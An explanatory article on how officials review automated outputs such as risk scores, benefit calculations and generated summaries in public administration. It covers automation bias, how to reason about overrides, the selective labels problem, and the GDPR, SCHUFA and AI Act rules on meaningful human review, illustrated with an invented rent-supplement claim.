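# Human oversight of automated outputs in administrative decisions

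## How automated outputs enter administrative decisions

Human oversight of automated outputs means that an official checks what a computer system has produced about a person's case and has the power to change it. Public agencies rely on it when software helps them decide who receives a benefit, whom to investigate, which child may need protection or who may go home before trial. They usually say that a person makes the final decision, but this does not show how often that person changes the outcome or whether the change is an improvement. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to the process does not by itself produce better decisions.

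An administrative decision is a ruling by a public body, under powers given by legislation, on the rights, entitlements or duties of a particular person or organisation. Examples include granting a housing benefit, refusing a visa and demanding repayment of a tax credit. The statute fixes the outcome of some decisions once the facts are known, while others give the official discretion to choose between lawful outcomes or to weigh facts that no rule settles, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an interview. Judges who decide on bail exercise judicial rather than administrative power, but they use similar risk scores and have been studied closely.

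An automated output is anything a system produces for use in a case, from a calculated amount to a draft letter. The reviewer is the official who sees that output and can accept or change it, before or after it takes effect.

### One claim, from application to appeal

In an invented example, a claimant named Ana cleans offices part time and applies online for a rent supplement. The supplement is 400 euros a month, less 40% of any monthly earnings above 600 euros. Ana earns 900 euros a month, so she is legally entitled to 280 euros.

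However, her employer paid two months' wages together in March, so the payroll register that the agency consults shows 1,800 euros for that month. Within seconds of her application, a statistical model produces the first automated output, a risk score, by comparing her claim with past claims. The score ranks cases by the predicted chance of a stated event, here a misreported income. The gap between the 900 euros on her form and the 1,800 in the register raises her score, and the agency selects the highest-scoring claims for checking. A second program then uses the register's figure to calculate her entitlement. It subtracts 480 from 400 and returns an award of zero.

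A caseworker receives the claim with a short summary that a language model has written from 30 pages of documents. The summary gives Ana's income as 1,800 euros a month and omits the employer's letter on page 22 about the late wages. Below the summary, the screen shows a recommendation to refuse. The caseworker accepts it, and the system drafts the refusal letter. Ana asks the agency to reconsider, but a second official opens the same summary and upholds the refusal. She then appeals to a tribunal, brings her payslips and wins her 280 euros a month, half a year after she applied.

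The caseworker in this story saw a high score, a zero award, a summary and a recommendation that all agreed, and could easily have read the agreement as confirmation, even though all four rested on a single figure. The EDPS gives a similar case, in which income records conflict with declared income, as an example of when a welfare system should alert an official and hand over control. It also cautions agencies against assuming that a system will do so unless its designers have built in a way to detect such cases.

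### Calculation, prediction and generated text

Ana's file contains outputs of different kinds, and a reviewer has to check each kind differently.

The award of zero comes from a rule-based calculation. A programmer translated the statute into steps, which the computer applies to the data it receives. The EDPS counts such programs as automated decision-making, alongside those that use artificial intelligence. A reviewer with the rule and the payslips can redo the sum by hand. When the result is wrong, either the input was wrong, as with Ana's March wages, or the programmer misread the law. Misreading the law is more serious because the program repeats the error in every claim of the same type, and a caseworker who sees one claim at a time may never notice the pattern.

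The risk score is a statistical prediction, produced by a rule that a model derives from records of past claims. If the model is well calibrated, a score of 30% means that about 30 of every 100 claims with that score contain a misreported income. The other 70 do not, even though the model is working as intended. A reviewer therefore cannot refute the score from Ana's file, but can add facts that the model lacked, like the letter on page 22, and judge whether they set her apart from the group. The agency also has to choose a cut-off above which a score becomes a flag. This is a policy choice, because a lower cut-off catches more misreported incomes but also puts more honest claimants through an investigation.

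A language model generates the summary and the draft letter word by word from the documents and its training. The result can read well but omit or invent a material fact. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the summary points to what is missing. A reviewer who wants to be sure must read the 30 pages, which uses up the time the summary was meant to save.

A recommendation can draw on any of these. The EDPS points out that the system may already have selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them before the recommendation reaches the screen. An official who formally decides alone may therefore be choosing at the end of a long automated process.

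### When the reviewer looks

An official can review an output before it takes effect, afterwards, or only when the person concerned appeals. The EDPS focuses on the first, because an official can then still prevent harm. Ana's caseworker had that opportunity. If the agency had sent refusals automatically and audited a sample each quarter, an auditor might have found the mistake, but Ana would have gone without the money in the meantime. Some harm occurs before an official has properly reviewed the output. In the EDPS's example, a system picks out people for arrest and search, and an officer may release them after a proper look, but the police have already stopped them.

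The timing of review also determines which errors people can find. Review on appeal reaches only people who know that something went wrong and have the energy to contest it, and overpaid claimants have little reason to appeal. Review before a decision takes effect can also miss errors if officials look only at the claims that a model has flagged. They can clear an honest claimant, but they cannot catch misreported income in a claim that the model passed.

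An official's place in the sequence does not guarantee any review. If officials accept outputs mainly because a computer produced them, the process is in effect automatic. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term it borrows from Wagner. Data protection law has its own tests for whether a person's involvement counts.

### Following and overriding

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from what the automated output recommends or implies. The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers override. Overriding an output differs from exercising discretion. A caseworker who corrects Ana's income overrides the output but exercises no discretion, because the law allows only one answer, 280 euros. A caseworker who accepts her excuse for a missed interview exercises discretion, even if the system recommended the same leniency.

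Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. Ana's caseworker would show it by reading the employer's letter and still refusing the claim. Researchers also apply the term to officials who don't look for contrary evidence once the computer has given an answer. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches a belief or stereotype the reviewer already holds. A caseworker who thinks that cleaners hide cash income might accept a high risk score for Ana but question the same score for a schoolteacher. That caseworker's override rate could still be ordinary, because the bias affects whose scores are questioned.

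Over-reliance means following automated outputs more often than their accuracy warrants. The term describes a pattern of behaviour, whatever the motive, so a reviewer with 200 files a day may over-rely without trusting the system at all. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) applies the term to single cases, where a person over-relies by accepting incorrect advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) also applies it to totals. If a system is right 70% of the time and people follow it in more than 70% of cases, they must be accepting some errors.

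*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports how often people adopted an AI model's suggestions, though on tasks unrelated to public administration. On a set of 122 low-confidence items, participants adopted the suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was correct and 61.0% of the time when it was incorrect, so they had only a limited ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

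An agency will struggle to produce such figures about its own staff. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies decisions by comparing a person's initial view with the advice and the final choice. For example, it counts someone who starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches as having over-relied. When the initial view already matches the advice, the result doesn't show whether the person relied on it. Most offices have no record of an initial view, because the caseworker sees the recommendation on opening the file. Schoeffer and colleagues built their analysis around that arrangement for the same reason.

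### The arithmetic of overrides

For decisions with two possible outcomes, such as grant or refuse, a simple sum gives the effect of review on accuracy. Overriding a wrong output makes the decision right, and overriding a right output makes it wrong. Therefore:

net gain in correct decisions = errors corrected − correct outputs spoilt

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. One reviewer overrides 75 outputs (7.5%), of which 30 are wrong and 45 are right, so the number of correct decisions falls by 15. A second reviewer overrides only 20 outputs, all of them wrong, so the number rises by 20. For comparison, the table adds a third reviewer who overrides 75 outputs at random. On average, 10% of those are wrong, the same share as among all outputs.

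| | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 75 | 20 | 75 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 30 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Right outputs spoilt | 45 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Share of overrides that hit an error | 40% | 100% | 10% |
| Correct decisions (900 without review) | 885 | 920 | 840 |

An override rate alone therefore doesn't measure the quality of review. Of the two real reviewers, the one who intervened more often made the decisions worse, while the one who rarely intervened improved them. With 75 overrides, the final number of correct decisions could be anywhere from 825 to 975, depending on which outputs the reviewer overrode. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their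 accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%. The rate is conclusive only at the extremes. A reviewer who never overrides changes nothing, and Schoeffer and colleagues show that one who overrides more than twice as many outputs as there are errors must lower accuracy. In the example, that limit is 200 overrides, since at most 100 can correct an error and the rest replace correct outputs with wrong ones.

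Second, review raises accuracy only if more than half of the overridden outputs were wrong, which is a demanding condition. Only 40% of the outputs the first reviewer overrode were wrong. That was four times the rate expected by chance, but accuracy was still lower than with no review. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that if a system does better than a coin toss, a reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones can never raise its expected accuracy.

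The condition also becomes harder to meet as systems improve. The first reviewer overturned 30% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, a ratio of six. Because there were nine right outputs for every wrong one, the ratio had to be above nine for the reviewer to correct more outputs than they spoiled. With a worse system that made 200 errors in 1,000 outputs, the same reviewer, overturning outputs at the same rates, would correct 60 errors and spoil 40 correct outputs, a gain of 20. With a system that was right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to be above 99. If an agency replaces a mediocre tool with a good one, reviewers who used to reduce the number of errors may therefore start to increase it, even if they work exactly as before.

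This also means that a reviewer can over-rely on the system and still improve accuracy. The second reviewer did so, leaving 80 errors uncorrected and following the system in 98% of cases although it was right in only 90%, which is over-reliance by the definition above. The first reviewer followed the system in 92.5% of cases, closer to the rate at which it was right, but made the decisions less accurate.

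Experiments suggest that people using a system seldom outperform both people alone and the system alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that reported the accuracy of people alone, the algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with the algorithm's help were the most accurate in 16 of the articles.

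The sum works only when there are exactly two possible outcomes. When there are more, rejecting a wrong output does not identify the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who rejected an incorrect suggestion reached the correct answer only 28.9% of the time. A caseworker who rightly rejects Ana's award of zero may still replace it with the wrong amount.

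It also treats all errors as equal, which they rarely are in administration. McLaughlin and Spiess assign a separate loss to each kind of error, such as a company turning away a good worker or hiring a poor one. They then split the total loss into the loss from always following the algorithm and the amount that human departures from it add or save. The same approach works for benefits claims. Suppose that wrongly refusing a claim does four times as much harm as wrongly paying one, and that all of the first reviewer's 75 overrides turned refusals into grants. The 30 good overrides each avert 4 units of harm and the 45 bad ones each cause 1, so the overrides avert a net 75 units. If all 75 had instead turned grants into refusals, the good overrides would avert 30 units and the bad ones would cause 180, for a net harm of 150.

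The threshold of one half therefore moves in opposite directions for the two kinds of override. If a wrong refusal does *k* times as much harm as a wrong payment, overrides in the claimant's favour do good when more than 1/(1 + *k*) of them correct errors, and overrides against the claimant do good only when more than *k*/(1 + *k*) do. If *k* is 4, those shares are 20% and 80%. The value of *k* has to come from outside this calculation. The two harms may also fall on different parties. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that in lending, a default most directly hurts the lender and a mistaken refusal most directly hurts the applicant. In benefits, the agency bears much of the cost of overpayment and the claimant bears the harm of refusal, so an agency that sets *k* by its own budget will set it too low.

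### Why the quality of overrides is hard to measure

This assumes that somebody knows which 100 outputs were wrong. An expert can find errors in calculations by reworking a sample of files. To check a prediction, the agency has to wait for the outcome, and its own decision often prevents it from observing that outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this problem its name and illustrates it with bail. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model tries to predict. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, so it has no label for defendants who are detained.

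As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. He found that repayment records showed whether a loan officer had been right to approve an application the software would have refused, but there were no such records when the officer had refused an application the software would have approved, because no loan had been made. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the same gap wherever decisions screen people in or out. One example is child protection hotlines, where outcomes are known only for the reports that staff screen in, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes.

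Because of this gap, overrides can be checked against outcomes in one direction but not the other. If a tool recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, it later becomes clear whether the judge was right, but if the tool recommends release and the judge detains, no one can learn whether the defendant would have returned to court. The statistics, and perhaps the newspapers, therefore include mistaken releases but not needless detentions. In benefit checks, the lenient overrides are the ones that can't be assessed. If an official dismisses a fraud flag and no one investigates, the file looks the same whether or not the claimant was honest. An agency that scores its reviewers only on known outcomes will therefore assess only some of their overrides, and those will not be a random sample.

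Analysts can estimate the missing outcomes from those of similar people, for instance by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and record. But the judge may have detained them for a reason that no database contains, such as something said in the courtroom. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if the decision-maker had information beyond the recorded data, the data generally fix only a range for how well an algorithm would have done. To get a single figure, the analyst must assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of whose outcome becomes visible was unrelated to the outcome itself, and that people of every recorded type had some chance of either decision. The first assumption rules out any useful private knowledge on the judge's part.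 Such knowledge is one of the main reasons for having a human reviewer, so a study that makes this assumption has partly assumed the answer to the question it set out to test.

D'Amour's article comments on a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomly assigns cases to officials who see an algorithm's recommendation or to officials who do not. If an outcome depends on the decision itself and not on how the official reached it, such a trial can measure exactly how much the algorithm improved or worsened the officials' decisions. It gives only upper and lower bounds on how the officials compare with the algorithm alone, which is the comparison that matters for overrides. The gap between the bounds grows with the number of people whom officials refused and the algorithm would have accepted. Suppose there are 50 such people among 1,000 loan applicants. If all 50 would have repaid, the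 algorithm alone would have made 50 fewer mistakes about them than the officials did; if all would have defaulted, it would have made 50 more. Combining the data from both groups of officials narrows the gap but does not eliminate it.

Some agencies could obtain the missing outcomes directly. A benefits office can investigate a random sample of the flags that its reviewers dismissed, though this takes some staff time and intrudes somewhat on honest claimants. A court could obtain its missing outcomes only by releasing people whom a judge had just decided to detain.

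## What the law asks of a human reviewer

Legislators and courts have set rules for human review without good measurements of it. Under European data protection law, the first question is whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision. If nobody did, the law treats the decision as automated and forbids it unless an exception applies. The caseworker who refused Ana's rent supplement opened the file and accepted a recommendation. Whether that legally counts as a human decision depends on what the caseworker did before accepting it, and perhaps on how the office usually treats such recommendations.

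### When a reviewed decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The leading case on its meaning is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the credit agency involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability or economic situation. Ana's risk score is profiling, and the refusal of a benefit plainly has a legal effect, so in a case like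 hers the dispute is about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need legal authorisation, because it has no contract with its claimants and people who need rent money can hardly refuse consent freely. According to the court, the authorising law must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision.

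Human review therefore matters in law both before and after a decision. If an official takes a real part before the decision is made, Article 22 does not apply. If the agency has authority to automate the decision, an official must be available afterwards to review it for anyone who asks. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that review on request, like an appeal, does not help people who lack the means or knowledge to use it.

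Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the GDPR does not define how much an official must do for a decision to fall outside it. Regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which an agency could just have someone click through every file. Green quotes the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of European data protection authorities, which wrote in 2018 that oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote in 2020 that a rubber stamp does not take a decision outside Article 22. Both expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and to weigh the output alongside all the other available information.

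Ana's caseworker had the authority to change the decision, but read an automated summary instead of the 30 pages and so had nothing independent of the system to check its output against. By the regulators' criteria the refusal looks automated, though their guidance does not bind a court.

According to Green, both bodies also warn that if reviewers agree with a system too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. But in the override calculations, the reviewer who rarely intervened was the one who improved the decisions. A regulator who looked only at the rate of agreement would suspect that reviewer of rubber-stamping. The EDPS is more careful about such figures. It cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect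 trust in the tool, but says the figure also raises questions about how independent the officers' judgment was. A high rate of agreement is a reason to examine how reviewers handled individual cases.

### When the score is itself the decision

The SCHUFA judgment concerns the automated output rather than the person who reviews it. SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to meet their payments. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When OQ asked about her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the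 CJEU whether producing the score could already be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling. The score also had a significant effect, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was low.

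The court then considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal could be a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it either, because lenders generally don't have that information. Organisations could get round Article 22 by having one body calculate the score and another sign the decision. The court did not examine how carefully anyone at the bank had read OQ's application, and its reasoning did not require it to.

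How far this applies to a public agency is debatable. Part of the reasoning depends on one company producing the score and another making the decision. That part is weaker for an agency that runs its own model, because the agency holds the information the claimant wants. It applies more directly where a contractor or a central analytics unit scores claims for somebody else to decide. The result also depends on a finding of fact, since the score counted as a decision because banks almost always refused people with a low one (commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, 2023). Ana's risk score only sent her claim for checking. If officials clear most of the claims they check, the score has not determined the award, although an intrusive investigation might itself be a significant effect. The recommendation to refuse is closer to what SCHUFA produced.

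The judgment also suggests that an agency should track how often an adverse output leads to an adverse decision. Suppose a system recommends refusing 100 of 1,000 claims and granting the other 900, and officials grant 30 of those 100 but change nothing else. They have overridden only 3% of all outputs, which looks like rubber-stamping, yet they departed from 30% of the recommended refusals. If they had granted only 2, they would have followed 98% of the recommended refusals, and the recommendation would look much more like a SCHUFA score. The court set no threshold, so an agency somewhere between these two examples cannot be sure whether its system's recommendations would be treated like that score.

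If the automated output is itself the decision, the agency needs a law that authorises it, even if a caseworker is involved at the end of the process. The CJEU requires that law to provide a right to human intervention and to oblige the organisation to use appropriate statistical procedures, correct inaccuracies, minimise the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and agencies

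The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires organisations to create the conditions in which a reviewer can do the job, rather than attaching consequences to the absence of a reviewer. These duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, including the assessment of eligibility for essential public benefits. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act covers less than the GDPR in one respect, because a program that only carries out rules written by people, like the one that calculated Ana's award, generally falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system.

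Article 14 concerns what the provider supplies. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, the first paragraph requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

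The fourth paragraph lists what the system must let the people assigned to oversee it do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies each item to Ana's claim.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for Ana's caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that late wages show up in the register as a jump in income |
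| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on outputs | Notice that the score, the award and the summary may all agree because they share a source |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Read a score of 30% as a statement about 100 similar claims, of which 70 are honest |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject the recommendation and award 280 euros |
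| 14(4)(e) | Intervene in the system or bring it safely to a halt | Stop further refusals if other claims show the same error |

Clause (b) is unusual for a law because it names automation bias, a term from psychology. Its wording covers any tendency to rely or over-rely automatically, so it includes over-reliance as well as automation bias in the narrower sense. The clause requires awareness, but the provider does not have to show that awareness makes reviewers rely on the system any less. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Caseworkers who know about the bias also need time to read the case material. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), two legal scholars, argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the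 awareness duty to be difficult to enforce.

The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

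According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an agency that deploys a system must use it in line with its instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support. The July text in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendments left these duties unchanged. The list does not include time, so if an agency gave trained officials full authority but only two minutes per file, a critic would have to argue that two minutes is not "necessary support". The article also leaves the agency free to organise its own staff when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

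Other parts of Article 26 might have helped Ana more than the staffing rule. An agency must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty could cover a register that makes late wages look like a pay rise. The agency must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds missing from the EU database. It must also tell people when it uses a system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about them.

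The agency must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Ana won her appeal six months after she applied, so an agency that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence at about the time the tribunal heard her case. For decisions that people can appeal, an appropriate period is surely longer. Even complete logs may not show what a reviewer read or why they agreed, and neither article expressly requires the agency to check whether its reviewers catch errors.

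These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For systems listed in Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products. Some tools already in use may have longer. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, lists 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities.

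According to slides published by the Council of the EU on the original proposal, no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The postponement therefore also delays Article 86 of the Act, which entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. For now, a claimant like Ana has to rely on the GDPR and national administrative law.

### Rules outside the EU

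Many countries have adopted versions of Article 22. Green found that Kenya and South Africa prohibit solely automated decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but require protections for the people concerned.

The UK has moved from the first model towards the second. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, as passed in June 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This puts the guidance against rubber-stamping into statute. But the Act also lifts the general prohibition for decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation may automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention on request. More of the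 protection therefore depends on the affected person acting after the decision. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in the 2021 wording that Green quotes, requires a human to make the final decision in federal cases likely to have a high or very high impact. It also requires specific points of human intervention earlier in the process, which is useful because the system may already have settled the facts by the final step. An agency could still comply fully with the directive while its official accepts whatever the system produces.

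Under US federal policy, as in the SCHUFA judgment, the requirements depend on the role the output plays in the decision. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must then test the system before use, train its operators, arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people access to human review and an appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular use. The memorandum is an internal government instruction, so a later administration can replace it without legislation.

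US state rules are narrower but sometimes more exact. Washington State's 2020 facial recognition law, another of Green's examples, requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that use the technology. In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules on what a reviewer must do, though they apply to businesses and not to public agencies. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, have the authority to change the decision, and analyse the output together with other relevant information, which Ana's caseworker would have struggled to do.

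### Conditions under which a reviewer can work

The EDPS paper of September 2025 helps explain why a reviewer who satisfies all these rules may still fail, though it does not interpret the law. It describes as flawed twelve assumptions about oversight. Designers assume that the system will stay within the conditions they planned for and will hand over unusual cases. Other assumptions are that automation leaves human judgment unaffected, that a supervised process is not automated, that a person and a machine together do better than either alone, and that explanations improve oversight. Agencies also assume that reviewers have real authority and a workable way to override the system, and that review can make up for a poor system. The remaining assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and want the right outcome.

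In the paper's example from Poland, several of these assumptions failed together. Between 2014 and 2019, the public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. The software let advisers override the category, so they formally had the authority that Article 26 of the AI Act will require. But they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

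Even a reviewer with every practical advantage may put the employer's interests first. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that feature. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. This is a problem for rules that rely mainly on the reviewer's training and authority, since the employer usually provides both.

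The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS holds organisations as well as individual reviewers responsible for these conditions. Reviewers should have enough time and be able to override without fear of consequences. Their training should include cases where the system failed, because research has found that direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias. Where time allows, they can record their own view before the recommendation appears, which would also give the agency a record of their initial judgment that most offices lack.

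A second reader can also help, depending on how the two reviews are arranged. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which one official checks another's decision, from parallel review, in which both assess the case without knowing what the other decided. The second reader of Ana's file came to it after the refusal and opened the same summary. Two officials who each read the 30 pages independently would have had a much better chance of finding the letter about her wages.

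The paper is less consistent on explanations. It lists the belief that they improve oversight as a flawed assumption, but later recommends that systems explain their decisions. It tries to reconcile the two by noting that many scholars prefer simple models, whose reasoning a person can follow, for high-stakes decisions. The research that the EDPS cites is mixed on explanations added to a complex model, which can help reviewers engage with it or make them trust it too much.

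The EDPS says that when officials rely heavily on recommendations, an agency should presume that the process is automated and apply the corresponding safeguards. This precaution would keep the agency in line with the SCHUFA judgment. The EDPS also says that no reviewer can fix a system that is scientifically unreliable or conflicts with fundamental rights. It wants institutions to evaluate systems publicly and approve them before use, a proposal Green had developed three years earlier.

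### Green's case against relying on review

Green surveyed 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public algorithms. They were 23 laws and bills, 8 pieces of guidance, and 10 documents about risk scores in US criminal justice and child protection. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 call for meaningful human involvement. He found them through recent legislation, academic literature, the press and the records of two controversial kinds of tool, so the proportions do not represent the world's laws. His argument depends more on the documents' shared assumption that people can carry out the prescribed oversight.

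One researcher argues that people mostly cannot oversee predictive tools effectively. Agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction. In the studies he cites, people followed inaccurate recommendations and discounted accurate ones, and their overrides usually made predictions worse. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations did not reliably help, and sometimes they increased trust in wrong advice.

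Green's second criticism is that the requirement makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial reoffending risk score, at sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence cannot improve sentencing. In his view, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough and whether it belonged in sentencing at all, but the judge's discretion allowed the court to avoid both questions.

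Human review also changes who gets blamed. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The system's vendors and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to put such a system into use. Article 26 of the AI Act partly addresses this complaint by placing duties on the agency as an organisation, but the agency can still blame the trained and authorised official whose name is on the decision.

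Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which puts the main check before an agency adopts a system. The agency must first justify the system in writing. The proposal would ban some uses regardless of accuracy, and Green names facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most of the decision, and too much human involvement could lower its quality. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

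Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to rely on reviewers must also show that they can do the job. He suggests laboratory experiments with lay people, then with practitioners, followed by continued monitoring once the system is in use. The public or an elected body then reviews the agency's report and must approve it before the agency can go ahead. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

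Defenders of human review can reply that it works under some conditions. Green cites a study of child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their tool's errors. He also accepts that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation can help. These exceptions count against a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they barely weaken his proposal, because if review works in some offices and fails in others, it is reasonable to ask each agency for evidence about its own.

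A stronger objection is that most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, which a reviewer cannot check against the file. Ana's income is a fact, and a caseworker with her payslips can correct it without having to predict better than the tool. Green also reports that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, even though they are usually wrong when they depart from it. Bad overrides therefore don't settle whether an agency should give its staff a tool, because the staff may still do better with it than without it. Green makes unaided human judgment the default in mixed cases, so he requires evidence only from those who favor using a tool, although he acknowledges that officials can also be inconsistent and biased.

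The burden of proof would also be harder to meet for some outputs than for others. An agency trying to show that its reviewers improve fraud flags or detention decisions faces the problem of selective labels, and laboratory experiments cannot supply the missing outcomes. Proof is feasible for summaries and calculations. The agency could take old files with known answers, plant errors like the missing letter on page 22, and count how many its caseworkers find with and without the recommendation on the screen.

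## Experiments with constructed cases

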